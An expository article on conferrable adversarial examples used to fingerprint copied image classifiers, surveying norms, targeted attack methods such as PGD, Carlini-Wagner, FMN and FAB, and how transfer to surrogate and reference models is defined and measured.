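# Small adversarial perturbations that must meet conditions on many models at once

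## The problem and the terms in which it is stated

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gives a wrong answer. The best-known cases are photographs. A change too faint for a person to notice can make an image classifier label a picture of a dog as an aeroplane. Much of the research is about fooling one particular model. A harder problem is to find a single small change that makes a chosen model and nearly every copy of it give the same chosen wrong answer, while almost no model trained independently for the same task gives that answer. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum posed this problem in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (2019) as a way to recognise copied models. They call the examples that solve it "conferrable" because the error passes from a model to its copies.

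### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes an image as a list $x$ of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, and computes a raw score for each class. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people usually read as probabilities:

$$\text{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

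Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 for dog, cat and aeroplane into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It preserves the order of the scores, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability, and that class is the model's answer, $M(x)$. The margin of a class is its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, so a class with a positive margin is the model's answer. In the example, dog has a margin of 1 and cat has a margin of −1.

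An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the input $x$. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong class $t$, the target class, and succeeds only if $M(x+\delta)=t$. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, regard the untargeted attack as a shortcut for running the targeted attack against every wrong class and keeping the result closest to $x$.

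Copy detection depends on the targeted form. Lukas and colleagues point out that a network with random weights also misclassifies most images, so counting errors alone could not distinguish it from a faithful copy. If such a network spreads its answers evenly over ten classes, it will misclassify a dog nine times in ten but label it an aeroplane only one time in ten.

### Measuring the size of a change

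The infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest absolute change to any single input value, $\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$. The 2-norm is its Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$. In a grey image of four pixels, changing every pixel by 0.02 gives an infinity norm of 0.02 and a 2-norm of 0.04. Changing only one pixel, by 0.04, gives 0.04 in both norms. The two changes are therefore the same size in the 2-norm, but the single-pixel change is twice as large in the infinity norm.

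A limit of $\varepsilon$ on the infinity norm allows any number of pixel values to change, each by at most $\varepsilon$. The gap between the infinity norm and the 2-norm grows with the size of the image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and changing every one of them by 0.025 gives an infinity norm of 0.025 but a 2-norm of about 1.39. Neither norm matches human perception exactly, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is better.

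Lukas and colleagues use a budget of 0.025 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 0.15 on 100 classes from ImageNet32, a version of the larger ImageNet collection with shrunken images. If pixels run from 0 to 1, these budgets are about 6 and 38 of 255 grey levels. But in an early version of the work, the team rescaled each colour channel to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the budgets apply to the rescaled values, they equal at most half as many grey levels, because values between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5.

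### Source, surrogate and reference models

Suppose a company trains an image classifier at some expense and charges customers to classify their images. Later, a competitor opens a similar service. The company suspects that the competitor sent many unlabelled images to its classifier and trained a model on those images and the answers. The company cannot inspect the competitor's weights. It can only send images to the competitor's service and read the answers, so it has to decide which images to send.

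To detect copies of its model, the company needs images on which the model makes unusual mistakes that a copy would repeat. A set of such images with the expected answers is called a fingerprint. Ordinary photographs are of little use because two good classifiers for the same task agree on most of them, whether or not one is a copy. Tests on suspect models are needed to show whether fingerprints expose copies.

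The company's model is the source model $M$. A surrogate model is one that somebody derived from $M$, for example by training on its answers. A reference model is one that somebody trained for the same task without any use of $M$, possibly on the very same images. Lukas and colleagues define the set of surrogates recursively:

$$\mathcal{S}_M = \{\,\text{distill}(S,D) \;:\; S\in\mathcal{S}_M\cup\{M\}\,\}$$

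Here "distill" means training a new model on a dataset $D$ with labels from an existing model. A copy of a copy is thus also a surrogate. The definition is meant to include fine-tuning, which continues training the original weights, and pruning, which deletes some of them. The team assumes the copier can see all of $M$'s weights, while the owner can only query the suspect.

Other papers use these words differently. In work on transfer attacks, such as *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a surrogate is any model an attacker uses to build examples against another model that the attacker cannot access. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) keeps both copied and independent models in "surrogate pools", and *IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls both kinds "reference model sets".

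### The problem statement and its gaps

The paper reached its published form at a machine-learning conference, as Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2021). An appendix to that version states the problem for a harmless input $x$ and a target class $t$, with $\mathcal{S}$ for the surrogates and $\mathcal{R}$ for the references:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise } \delta \text{ such that}\quad & M(x+\delta)=t\\
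& \Pr_{S\in\mathcal{S}}[S(x+\delta)=t]\approx 1\\
& \Pr_{R\in\mathcal{R}}[R(x+\delta)\neq t]\approx 1\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon
\end{aligned}
$$

The source and nearly all surrogates must output the target class, nearly all references must not, and no input value may change by more than $\varepsilon$.

The problem as stated both minimises the perturbation's size and sets a limit on it. (A perturbation is a list of numbers, so "minimise $\delta$" has to mean minimise its norm.) One could look for the smallest perturbation that meets the conditions and reject it if it exceeds the limit, or look for the perturbation within the limit that meets the conditions as fully as possible. These two problems have different solutions. On the source model alone, the smallest perturbation stops at the decision boundary, where the target class ties with another class, and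 Yang and colleagues note that points on the boundary are highly vulnerable to modifications of the model. In their experiments, Lukas and colleagues fix $\varepsilon$ and report how well the resulting examples transfer, so in practice they limit size rather than minimise it.

The condition on the source model is exact, but it leaves the choice of $t$ open. The owner can fix $t$ beforehand, or run any attack and use whichever wrong class the source gives. The early version of the paper allows the second, looser procedure, provided that the other models are then checked against the same class. The statement also does not require $t$ to be wrong. With a single model, this would allow a trivial solution, since Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019) observe in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* that $\delta=0$ suffices when the target is the label the input already has. The condition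 on references mostly rules this out, because on an easy photograph the references would also give the correct class. A zero perturbation can still be a good solution for a photograph that the source and its surrogates misclassify in the same way and the references do not. Geng and colleagues mention a fingerprinting method, AKH, that starts from naturally misclassified images.

The problem as stated omits the constraint that the perturbed input be valid, with every pixel inside its permitted range. Carlini and Wagner impose this constraint, as do Gambella and colleagues. Under it, a fully white pixel can only get darker, whatever the perturbation budget.

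No exact threshold defines "about 1". For ImageNet32 the team trained 14 surrogates and 15 references, and with 14 models a single miss lowers the share to 0.93, so whether 0.93 is close enough is a matter of judgment. To compare examples, the team multiplies the share of surrogates that give $t$ by the share of references that do not, and calls the product the conferrability score. It is 1 when both conditions hold perfectly and 0 when all models give $t$ or none do. Intermediate values are ambiguous. A score of 0.5 may mean that all the surrogates and half the references give $t$, or that half the surrogates and none of the references do. A reference that gives a wrong class other than $t$ counts the same as one that classifies the example correctly.

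The sets of models are the vaguest part of the problem statement, which refers to a probability over models without specifying a distribution. Yang and colleagues pose nearly the same problem, but they drop "about" and require every pirated model, and no independent one, to output the target class. They note that both sets are infinite, so they use finite pools instead. They also replace worst-case values with quantiles, because the worst case could leave no solution.

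Taken literally, the recursive definition of surrogates includes a model that learned almost nothing because it was distilled on only a handful of images, and no small perturbation could reliably control that model's answer. Lukas and colleagues mean copies that perform about as well as the source. Among references, one with the same architecture and training images as the source probably shares more of its errors than one with a different architecture and different data. A perturbation could therefore easily meet the reference condition on one population of references and fail it on another, so any claim to have solved the problem holds only for the models someone chose to train.

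Lukas and colleagues name two difficulties in solving the problem. The first is finding local minima close to the global minimum. The usual search follows gradients from the starting image and stops where no small step improves the result, which may be far from the best perturbation. Gambella and colleagues describe even the plain targeted problem, which involves only one model, as hard to solve to optimality for neural networks. The second difficulty is using as few surrogate and reference models as possible. Training them is a one-time expense for the owner, but it can be prohibitive where even one model is expensive to train. The two difficulties also interact, because a search over few models may find a perturbation that meets the conditions only on those models.

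### Why solutions should exist

It is not obvious that any perturbation meets all the conditions. Lukas and colleagues start from the intuition that a copy is more likely than an independent model to inherit the source model's weaknesses. In the early version of the paper, they turn this into an argument. Let $A$ be the set of targeted adversarial examples that work on the source and all its surrogates, and let $B$ be the set of those that also work on all the references. They assume that $A$ is not empty and that $A$ and $B$ are not equal. It follows that at least one example is in $A$ but not in $B$, which makes it a conferrable example.

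The argument is valid (the premise that the sets differ is enough, since $B$ lies inside $A$), but it proves less than the problem requires. An example outside $B$ fails to fool at least one reference, but with 15 references it might still fool the other 14, for a conferrability score of 0.07. Showing that some examples fool almost none of the references requires evidence about actual models.

An input that fools a model can plausibly fool its copy too, and vice versa. *Model Mimic Attack* (2024) contains a theorem about when adversarial examples made for a copy also fool the original. In each of many rounds, an attacker trains a student model on a teacher's answers and finds an adversarial example for the student near a given input. Under assumptions about how well the student learns and how smoothly its difference from the teacher varies near that input, one of these examples eventually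 fools the teacher too. If this happens because the student and teacher become similar around the input, adversarial examples for the teacher should also fool the student. But a competitor who copies a model has no particular reason to make the copy accurate around the images that the owner will later use as a test.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, gives better evidence that examples can fool the source without fooling the references. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, along with ten more from new random starts. The search pushed the first network towards the target class and the other ten towards the correct class, using perturbations of at most 8/255 in the infinity norm. The examples fooled the first network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained ResNet18 only 0.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% and 52.1% for an ordinary search. So the source and reference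 conditions can be met together, at least for references of the same architecture, but Nakkiran did not test copies.

In a follow-up, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) made non-transferring examples by the same method, then applied mild flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to the images. On the attacked model, about 86% went back to their original class and only 4% kept the target class, compared with 95% of examples from an ordinary search. Their explanation is that ordinary examples exploit real statistical patterns in the data, which any model trained on that data tends to pick up, whereas non-transferring ones exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights. If this explanation is complete, conferrable examples may not be able to rely on either, because patterns in the data would reach the references as well as the surrogates,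 and blind spots of one set of weights might not survive the training of a copy. They would need to exploit quirks of the source model that show up in its answers strongly enough for a copy to learn them.

Such quirks seem to exist, though few examples are close to ideal. On CINIC, a larger dataset related to CIFAR-10, the first search method of Lukas and colleagues averaged a conferrability score of 0.47, compared with 0.20 for the ordinary iterative attack it builds on. A fingerprint pools many inputs, so it can work even when most of them fall well short of the ideal of about 1 on both counts.

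## Solving the problem for one model: perturbation size and target class

Without the conditions on surrogates and references, the problem is an ordinary targeted attack on a single model, which means finding a small $\delta$ such that $M(x+\delta)=t$. Nearly all methods for such attacks predate 2025, and several are still in use.

### Two forms of the search

The first standard form minimises the size of the perturbation:

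$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_\infty \quad\text{subject to}\quad M(x+\delta)=t,\;\; x+\delta\in[0,1]^d$$

The second fixes a budget and makes the target class as strong as possible within it:

$$\text{minimise } L_t(x+\delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\;\; x+\delta\in[0,1]^d$$

The last constraint keeps all $d$ pixel values valid. The loss $L_t$ is a number that falls as the model gets closer to answering $t$. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) calls the resulting perturbations "optimized" and "constrained". *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) calls the methods minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks, and treats both as ways to solve one problem with the competing goals of a small perturbation and a low loss.

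Suppose the nearest image that the model assigns to class $t$ is 3 grey levels away, and the budget is 8. A minimum-norm attack stops at 3, where $t$ scores only just above the other classes. A fixed-budget attack will generally use all 8 to raise $t$'s score as far above the others as it can. The minimum-norm form has a practical advantage for measuring a classifier's robustness, because it gives one distance per image, and the success rate at every budget can be calculated from those distances. A fixed-budget attack has to be run again for each budget.

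A fixed-budget solver can still give an approximate minimum if it is run repeatedly, with $\varepsilon$ lowered after each success and raised after each failure. Dong and colleagues do this by binary search. Cinà and colleagues start at 1/255 (one grey level) for the infinity norm and double $\varepsilon$ after each failure, or halve it after each success, until they have one value that fails and one that works. They then bisect the interval. If 1 and 2 grey levels fail and 4 succeeds, three of their ten runs have been used, and the other seven shrink the interval from 2 levels to about 0.016. More runs narrow the interval further but leave fewer passes for each run. They allow 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model in total, so each of the ten runs gets only about 200.

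Bisection assumes that a solver that succeeds at 3 grey levels would also succeed at 4. A perfect solver would, because every perturbation that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one. A real solver can fail at 4 by bad luck, and the search then returns a perturbation size that is too large. The perturbation it finds is still a working adversarial example, so its size is an upper bound on the true minimum.

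### The linear case and the sign step

The minimum has a simple formula when the model is linear. Let $w$ be the weights of some score, for example the target's logit minus the logit of the current answer, and suppose that this score must rise by $s$ for the answer to change. A perturbation raises the score by

$$w\cdot\delta=\sum_i w_i\delta_i\;\le\;\sum_i |w_i|\,|\delta_i|\;\le\;\|\delta\|_\infty\,\|w\|_1$$

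where the 1-norm $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The infinity norm of a successful perturbation is therefore at least $s/\|w\|_1$. The perturbation that achieves this changes every input by the same amount, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative:

$$\delta_i=\frac{s}{\|w\|_1}\,\text{sign}(w_i)$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. If every weight has size 0.01 and $s=1$, the 1-norm of the weights is 30.72, and the smallest possible infinity norm of the perturbation is $1/30.72=0.0326$, or about 8 of 255 grey levels. Changing only one input would require a change of 100, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. The small perturbation works because its 3,072 small contributions all have the same sign and add up.

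Two practical constraints make the required perturbation larger. Images store whole grey levels, but the exact solution here changes each input by 8.3 levels. Changing every input by 8 levels raises the score by only 0.96, so some inputs have to change by 9. Carlini and Wagner solve the continuous problem and round the result. If the rounded image no longer fools the model, they repair it with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time. Pixel values also have a limited range. If half the inputs are already at the limit in the direction they need to move, only the other half can change, and the smallest sufficient infinity norm doubles to 0.065.

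When the weights differ in size, the best perturbation depends on the norm. For two inputs with weights 3 and 1, and again $s=1$, it is (0.25, 0.25) in the infinity norm and (0.3, 0.1) in the 2-norm. The 2-norm solution puts more of the change on the input with the larger weight.

Near any given image, a neural network is approximately linear, with its gradient playing the role of the weights. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given infinity norm is $-\alpha\,\text{sign}(g)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. A pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. The fast gradient sign method, an early attack, takes a single such step with $\alpha=\varepsilon$. It is quick, but it relies on the gradient at the original image remaining a good guide across the whole perturbation budget $\varepsilon$.

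Taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one relaxes that assumption. The steps can now add up to more than the budget, so the method has to correct the image each time:

$$x_{k+1}=\text{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(x+\text{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(x_k-\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla L_t(x_k))-x\big)\Big)$$

The inner clip brings each entry of the perturbation back between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. This is the projection onto the infinity-norm budget, and it takes little computation because each entry has its own limit. The outer clip restores the valid pixel range. With a budget of 8 grey levels, a pixel that starts at 250 can end anywhere from 242 to 255. People usually call the method projected gradient descent when it starts from a random point inside the budget, and the basic iterative method or iterative gradient sign when it starts from the image itself.

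Carlini and Wagner compared the one-step and iterative versions on a CIFAR-10 network. They gave each image a random target class and searched for the smallest $\varepsilon$ that worked. The one-step version reached the target on only 51% of images, with an average $\varepsilon$ of 0.029 when it succeeded. The iterative version reached it on all of them, with an average of 0.014.

### Losses that replace the target condition

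Gradient methods cannot use the condition $M(x+\delta)=t$ directly, because the model's answer is a class label that changes only when the image crosses a decision boundary. The label's derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the boundary, so it gives no direction in which to change the image. The logits change smoothly, so the usual remedy is to compute a loss from them.

Cross-entropy is the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. For a target class it is $-\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the softmax probability of $t$. Its gradient with respect to the image is

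$$\nabla(-\log p_t)=\sum_j p_j\nabla z_j-\nabla z_t$$

so a step against this gradient raises the target's logit and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities.

Carlini and Wagner prefer a loss based on the margin:

$$f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{j\ne t} z_j(x')-z_t(x'),\;-\kappa\Big)$$

The first term is the margin of the target class with its sign reversed, so it is negative once $t$ has the highest score. The loss keeps falling until $t$'s score exceeds the next highest by the confidence parameter $\kappa$, for example by 15 when $\kappa=15$. Setting $\kappa=0$ suits a search for the smallest perturbation, because the loss becomes flat as soon as $t$ has the highest score. They used $\kappa=0$ for their minimum-norm results and larger values to make examples that also fool a second model.

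The simplest loss is the logit loss, $-z_t$. It always pushes the target's logit up, however far ahead the target is. But it ignores the other logits, so a step that raises $z_t$ by 1 and another class's logit by 2 lowers the loss even though that class gains on the target.

These losses differ most in where their gradients vanish. The table below gives the size of each loss's derivative with respect to $z_t$ for a two-class model. It includes a fourth loss, $1-p_t$, which uses the probability without the logarithm.

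| Margin of the target | $1-p_t$ | Cross-entropy | Margin loss, $\kappa=15$ | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.000000002 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | 0.000045 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.000000002 | 0 | 1 |

The probability loss is almost flat at the start of an attack, when the target class scores far below the top class. Targeted cross-entropy has a strong gradient there and loses it only after the target becomes the top class. This loss of gradient hardly affects a search for the nearest boundary point, but it matters when the attack is meant to go well past the boundary. In an untargeted attack, the cross-entropy gradient is weak at the start, because the attack tries to raise the cross-entropy of the correct class, which usually scores far above the others at that point.

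A sign step ignores the size of the gradient, but rounding can still cause trouble when a derivative is as small as 0.000000002. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability within about 0.00000003 of 1 rounds to exactly 1. This happens once the leading class is ahead by about 17, and it makes that class's term in the gradient exactly zero. When the lead is a little over 100, the terms for the other classes also round to zero and the search cannot move.

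Leads that large do occur in networks trained with defensive distillation, a method meant to protect classifiers, because it inflated their logits. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of a network's logits summed to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it. Earlier attacks failed on distilled networks because the gradients rounded to zero, which made the networks look robust. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) had already shown that an attack could avoid this by shrinking the logits before the softmax. With two other minor changes to a standard attack, this produced the chosen wrong answer on 96.4% of images of handwritten digits.

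Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, found the same failure in a later defence. At a budget of 8/255, projected gradient descent on cross-entropy left a CIFAR-10 network with 90.2% accuracy, even though the network was not robust. When they divided the logits by a million, which does not change the network's predictions, the same attack cut the accuracy to 12.9%, or 2.5% with a larger step size.

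The choice of loss affects the result even when the gradients do not round to zero. Carlini and Wagner compared losses on handwritten digits with random targets, measuring perturbations in the 2-norm. Attacks using cross-entropy and the margin loss both succeeded on every image, but the average perturbation was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the margin loss. Attacks using a loss based on the raw probability, $\max(0.5-p_t,0)$, succeeded on only 55% of images.

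### The infinity norm as a penalty

Carlini and Wagner did not use a fixed budget. They put the size of the perturbation into the objective, next to the loss:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \|\delta\|+c\,f(x+\delta)$$

The constant $c$ sets the weight of the loss relative to the size of the perturbation. The best choice is to leave the image alone if $c$ is too small, while a value that is too large makes the first steps reduce the loss greedily, with little effect from the size term. In experiments, the smallest $c$ that produced a success was usually the best one. The raw probability loss performs poorly because its gradient is so small near the original image that $c$ had to be about a million on average to start the search, and that value is far too large once the image approaches the decision boundary.

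The approach works well for the 2-norm, whose gradient shrinks every entry of $\delta$ in proportion to its size. The infinity norm depends only on the largest entry, so even if $\delta$ has 3,072 entries, only that one receives a gradient from the penalty. Suppose the two largest entries are 0.50 and 0.49. The penalty reduces the first but does nothing to stop the second from growing. After one step they may be 0.49 and 0.50, and the search can go back and forth like this indefinitely.

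Their solution is to penalise every entry above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{minimise}\quad c\,f(x+\delta)+\sum_i \max(|\delta_i|-\tau,\,0)$$

The threshold $\tau$ starts at 1, where it has no effect. After each round of optimisation, if all the entries are below $\tau$, the method multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and starts the next round from the current solution. The search ends when some entry stays above $\tau$. The method brings all the large entries down together, which stops the oscillation, but it is slow. Going from 1 to 0.013, its average result for random targets on CIFAR-10, takes about 41 reductions, each with its own optimisation. The method also has to find a value of $c$ by starting low and doubling it after each failure.

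They handle the pixel range in an unusual way too. Clipping after each step can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, because the image is no longer where the optimiser left it. One of the alternatives they tested is to replace $\delta$ with a new variable $v$:

$$\delta_i=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(v_i)+1\big)-x_i$$

Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, the perturbed pixel lies between 0 and 1 for every value of $v_i$, so any standard optimiser can search over $v$ without constraints.

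### The Fast Minimum-Norm attack

Bisection runs a complete attack for each budget it tries. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduces FMN, an attack that instead adjusts the budget during a single run, alternating between updates to $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. For a targeted attack, FMN's loss $L$ is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, so $L$ is negative exactly when the target has the highest logit.

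Each iteration begins with the loss and its gradient $g$ at the current image. The attack then sets the budget by one of three rules:

$$
\varepsilon_k=\begin{cases}
\|\delta_{k-1}\|_\infty+L/\|g\|_1 & \text{if no perturbation has worked yet}\\
\varepsilon_{k-1}(1+\gamma_k) & \text{if an earlier one worked but this one does not}\\
\min\big(\varepsilon_{k-1}(1-\gamma_k),\,\|\delta^*\|_\infty\big) & \text{if this one works}
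\end{cases}
$$

where $\delta^*$ is the smallest successful perturbation so far. The first rule is the linear formula $s/\|w\|_1$ again, with the remaining gap in place of $s$ and the gradient in place of the weights. It estimates how much further away the boundary is and sets the budget to reach it. Once the attack has had a success, the true minimum is probably close, so the other two rules change the budget by only a small fraction $\gamma_k$.

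With the budget set, the attack updates $\delta$. It takes a step that lowers the loss, clips the perturbation to the new $\varepsilon$ and clips the image to the valid pixel range. The two updates pull in opposite directions. Suppose the true minimum is 0.0326, as in the linear example, and the first success comes with a budget of 0.034. If $\gamma$ is 0.05, the next budget is 0.0323. This is too small, so the perturbation fails and the budget goes back up to 0.0339. To make these swings die down, $\gamma_k$ shrinks over the $K$ iterations along a cosine curve:

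$$\gamma_k=\gamma_K+\tfrac12(\gamma_0-\gamma_K)\Big(1+\cos\frac{k\pi}{K}\Big)$$

The step size for $\delta$ follows the same schedule. While the budget oscillates, the image moves along the boundary towards a point closer to the original. The attack returns $\delta^*$ at the end.

A targeted attack can also start from an image that the model already assigns to the target class. Pintor and colleagues use a ten-step binary search between that image and the original to find a point near the boundary, then run FMN from there. The attack therefore starts with a valid solution, though the perturbation may be large.

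FMN originally divided the gradient by its 2-norm, which keeps the gradient's direction and so moves some pixels much more than others. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, replaced this with the sign step for the infinity norm. They also made the loss, optimiser and step-size schedule interchangeable. They dropped the first rule for $\varepsilon$ and started with no limit on size, because the linear estimate may need an extra gradient computation when the attack uses a different loss. They found that the estimate saves queries early on but makes little difference to the final result.

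That leaves many settings to choose. For each combination of loss, optimiser and schedule, Mura and colleagues run the attack with a few initial settings and record the median perturbation size over a set of images. They fit a statistical model that predicts the median for untried settings, use it to pick the next settings to test, and update it with each result. On 12 robust models, this tuned attack found smaller perturbations than the attacks they compared it with. The best settings can differ between models, so the tuning must be repeated for each new model.

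### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

Croce and Hein's attack, FAB, treats the network as linear around the current image, computes where the decision boundary would then be, and moves the image there. It has no step size and no loss to minimise.

Let $c$ be the original class and $l$ another class. If the logits were linear around the current image $x^{(i)}$, the boundary between the two classes would be a flat surface, a hyperplane. Its distance from $x^{(i)}$ in the infinity norm would be

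$$\frac{|z_l(x^{(i)})-z_c(x^{(i)})|}{\|\nabla z_l(x^{(i)})-\nabla z_c(x^{(i)})\|_1}$$

which is the linear formula once more. The attack computes this distance for every wrong class and picks the nearest hyperplane. It then finds the closest point on that hyperplane that is also a valid image. Leaving out the pixel range and clipping afterwards would be simpler, but clipping can move the point off the hyperplane. The exact solution costs little more than sorting the pixel values. If no valid image lies on the hyperplane, the attack moves to the valid image closest to it.

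An older method, DeepFool, also jumps to a linearised boundary. Each of its jumps starts from the current image, so nothing draws it back towards the original, and it often ends up further away than it needs to. FAB projects both the current image and the original $x$ onto the hyperplane and takes a weighted average of the two results. If the two distances to the hyperplane are $a$ for the current image and $b$ for the original, the weight on the original's projection is

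$$\alpha=\min\Big(\frac{a}{a+b},\,\alpha_{\max}\Big)$$

When the current image is close to the boundary, $\alpha$ is small and the attack stays near that image, because the linear approximation is reliable only there. On CIFAR-10, $\alpha$ is capped at 0.1. For example, with distances of 0.01 and 0.03, the formula gives 0.25 and the cap reduces it to 0.1.

The attack also overshoots each projection by 5%, which helps it cross the real, curved boundary. Whenever the new image fools the model, the attack moves the image 10% of the way back to the original. Before doing so, it records the perturbation if it is the smallest so far. After the last iteration, it searches briefly along the line between the original and the best result, because the overshoot usually leaves that result slightly beyond the boundary.

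Multiplying all the logits by a million multiplies both the numerator and denominator of FAB's distance formula by a million, so FAB takes the same path. Without any rescaling, FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3% on the network that kept 90.2% accuracy against projected gradient descent with cross-entropy. FAB still depends on gradients that describe the decision boundary. In tests by Cinà and colleagues, it was among the best infinity-norm attacks on some CIFAR-10 models but close to useless on one whose defence obscures its gradients.

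FAB needs some changes before it can solve the problem with a fixed target. It requires a gradient for every class, which takes a lot of computation with 1,000 classes, so Croce and Hein also offer a "targeted" version that always uses the hyperplane between the original class and one chosen class. But this version counts any misclassification as a success. To meet the condition $M(x+\delta)=t$, it would have to reject images that land in a third class and also have a way to deal with that class. For example, if an image crosses the boundary between dog and aeroplane but cat has the highest logit, the model still classifies it as cat.

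### Which methods remain in use

A 2026 evaluation gives a good picture of current practice. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, put together combinations of minimum-norm attacks to measure robustness under a limited number of queries. For the infinity norm they chose from three solvers:

- FMN.
- PDPGD, a primal-dual method that adjusts the trade-off between size and misclassification as it runs.
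- A new minimum-norm version of APGD, which is projected gradient descent with an automatic step size.

The APGD version uses FMN's method of changing the perturbation budget. The budget starts from the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, shrinks after a success and grows after a failure. Of the 12,000 queries in the largest infinity-norm combination, 7,500 went to APGD, 3,500 to PDPGD and 1,000 to FMN.

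Their baseline was AutoAttack, the standard fixed-budget test for published defences. It runs four attacks in sequence: two versions of APGD, FAB, and Square, which does not use gradients. So projected gradient descent, FMN and FAB are all still in use in some form, while the single-step sign method is used mainly as a component of the iterative ones. The Carlini and Wagner attack is not in the 2026 pool, and its infinity-norm version was already among the five weakest in the CIFAR-10 rankings of Cinà and colleagues, who limited every attack to 2,000 queries. Its margin loss has stayed in use more than its search procedure has, since FMN uses nearly the same loss. One version of APGD divides the margin by the spread of the largest logits, so that inflating the logits does not affect the loss.

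The rankings compare each attack with the best result that any tested attack achieved, which can itself be a poor local minimum. These solvers can therefore rank well without finding the true minimum.

### Why the target class matters

All these evaluations count any wrong answer as a success. Forcing a specific wrong class is harder, because an image belongs to class $t$ only if $z_t$ exceeds every other logit. A targeted attack on CIFAR-10 therefore has to satisfy nine inequalities at once, while an untargeted attack only needs one other logit to exceed that of the correct class.

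Carlini and Wagner found that on CIFAR-10, their infinity-norm attack needed an average change of 0.009 for the easiest wrong class, 0.013 for a random one and 0.019 for the hardest, or about 2, 3 and 5 grey levels. On ImageNet, the averages were 0.004 for any wrong class, 0.006 for a random target and 0.01 for the class the model considered least likely. The difficulty of the target matters much more for weak attacks. The single sign step succeeded on 99% of CIFAR-10 images with the easiest class and on 1% with the hardest.

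For one undefended model, then, a perturbation can meet the target condition within the budget. Even for the hardest class, the average perturbation size is below the 0.025 that Lukas and colleagues allow on CIFAR-10, at least if their budget refers to pixel values between 0 and 1. The rest of the budget is available for the conditions on other models.

A fixed target can also help when any misclassification counts as success. An untargeted margin loss compares the correct class with the highest-scoring wrong class, so the search may change direction abruptly whenever a different wrong class becomes the highest-scoring one. A fixed target avoids this, and separate runs towards several classes explore different parts of the decision boundary. Scionis and colleagues include runs aimed at the nine most likely wrong classes but keep any misclassification they produce, so the target "serves only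 to guide the trajectory".

It is less clear how much targeting specific classes helps. In the rankings of Cinà and colleagues, multi-target APGD came first for the infinity norm on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although its lead over plain APGD on CIFAR-10 was negligible. Croce and Hein report that targeting specific classes nearly always improved FAB on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but nearly always made it worse on handwritten digits. In the largest infinity-norm combination of 2026, targeted runs used only 100 of the 12,000 queries.

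An owner who wants to recognise copies can choose $t$ in the same way, by attacking the source model once for each wrong class and comparing the sizes of the perturbations. The class that needs the smallest perturbation may be a bad choice, because independently trained models may well make the same mistake, such as labelling a photograph of a dog as a cat. A more distant class needs a larger perturbation but is probably a less common error.

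## Stating and relaxing the probability conditions

An attack on a single model can be checked by testing whether $M(x+\delta)=t$. The conditions on surrogates and references are harder to check because they involve a probability over models, which can mean two different things.

### A share of a list or a chance over training runs

Suppose the owner trains 20 surrogates, and 19 of them assign a perturbed photograph to the target class. If the probability is defined as the share of these surrogates that do so, it is exactly 0.95. Lukas and colleagues call this share the transfer score.

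Under the other reading, the probability is the chance that a copy drawn from a distribution over possible copies, which may not exist yet, outputs $t$. The distribution depends on the random starting weights and image order used in training, and on the copier's choice of architecture, images and copying method. The owner ultimately needs this chance to be high, because the competitor's model will not be on the owner's list.

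The chance that a perturbation works on a copy depends on how common each kind of copy is. Suppose it works on 99% of fine-tuned copies but only 60% of copies trained from scratch on the source's answers. If nine copiers in ten fine-tune, the chance is about 95%. If only half do, it is about 80%.

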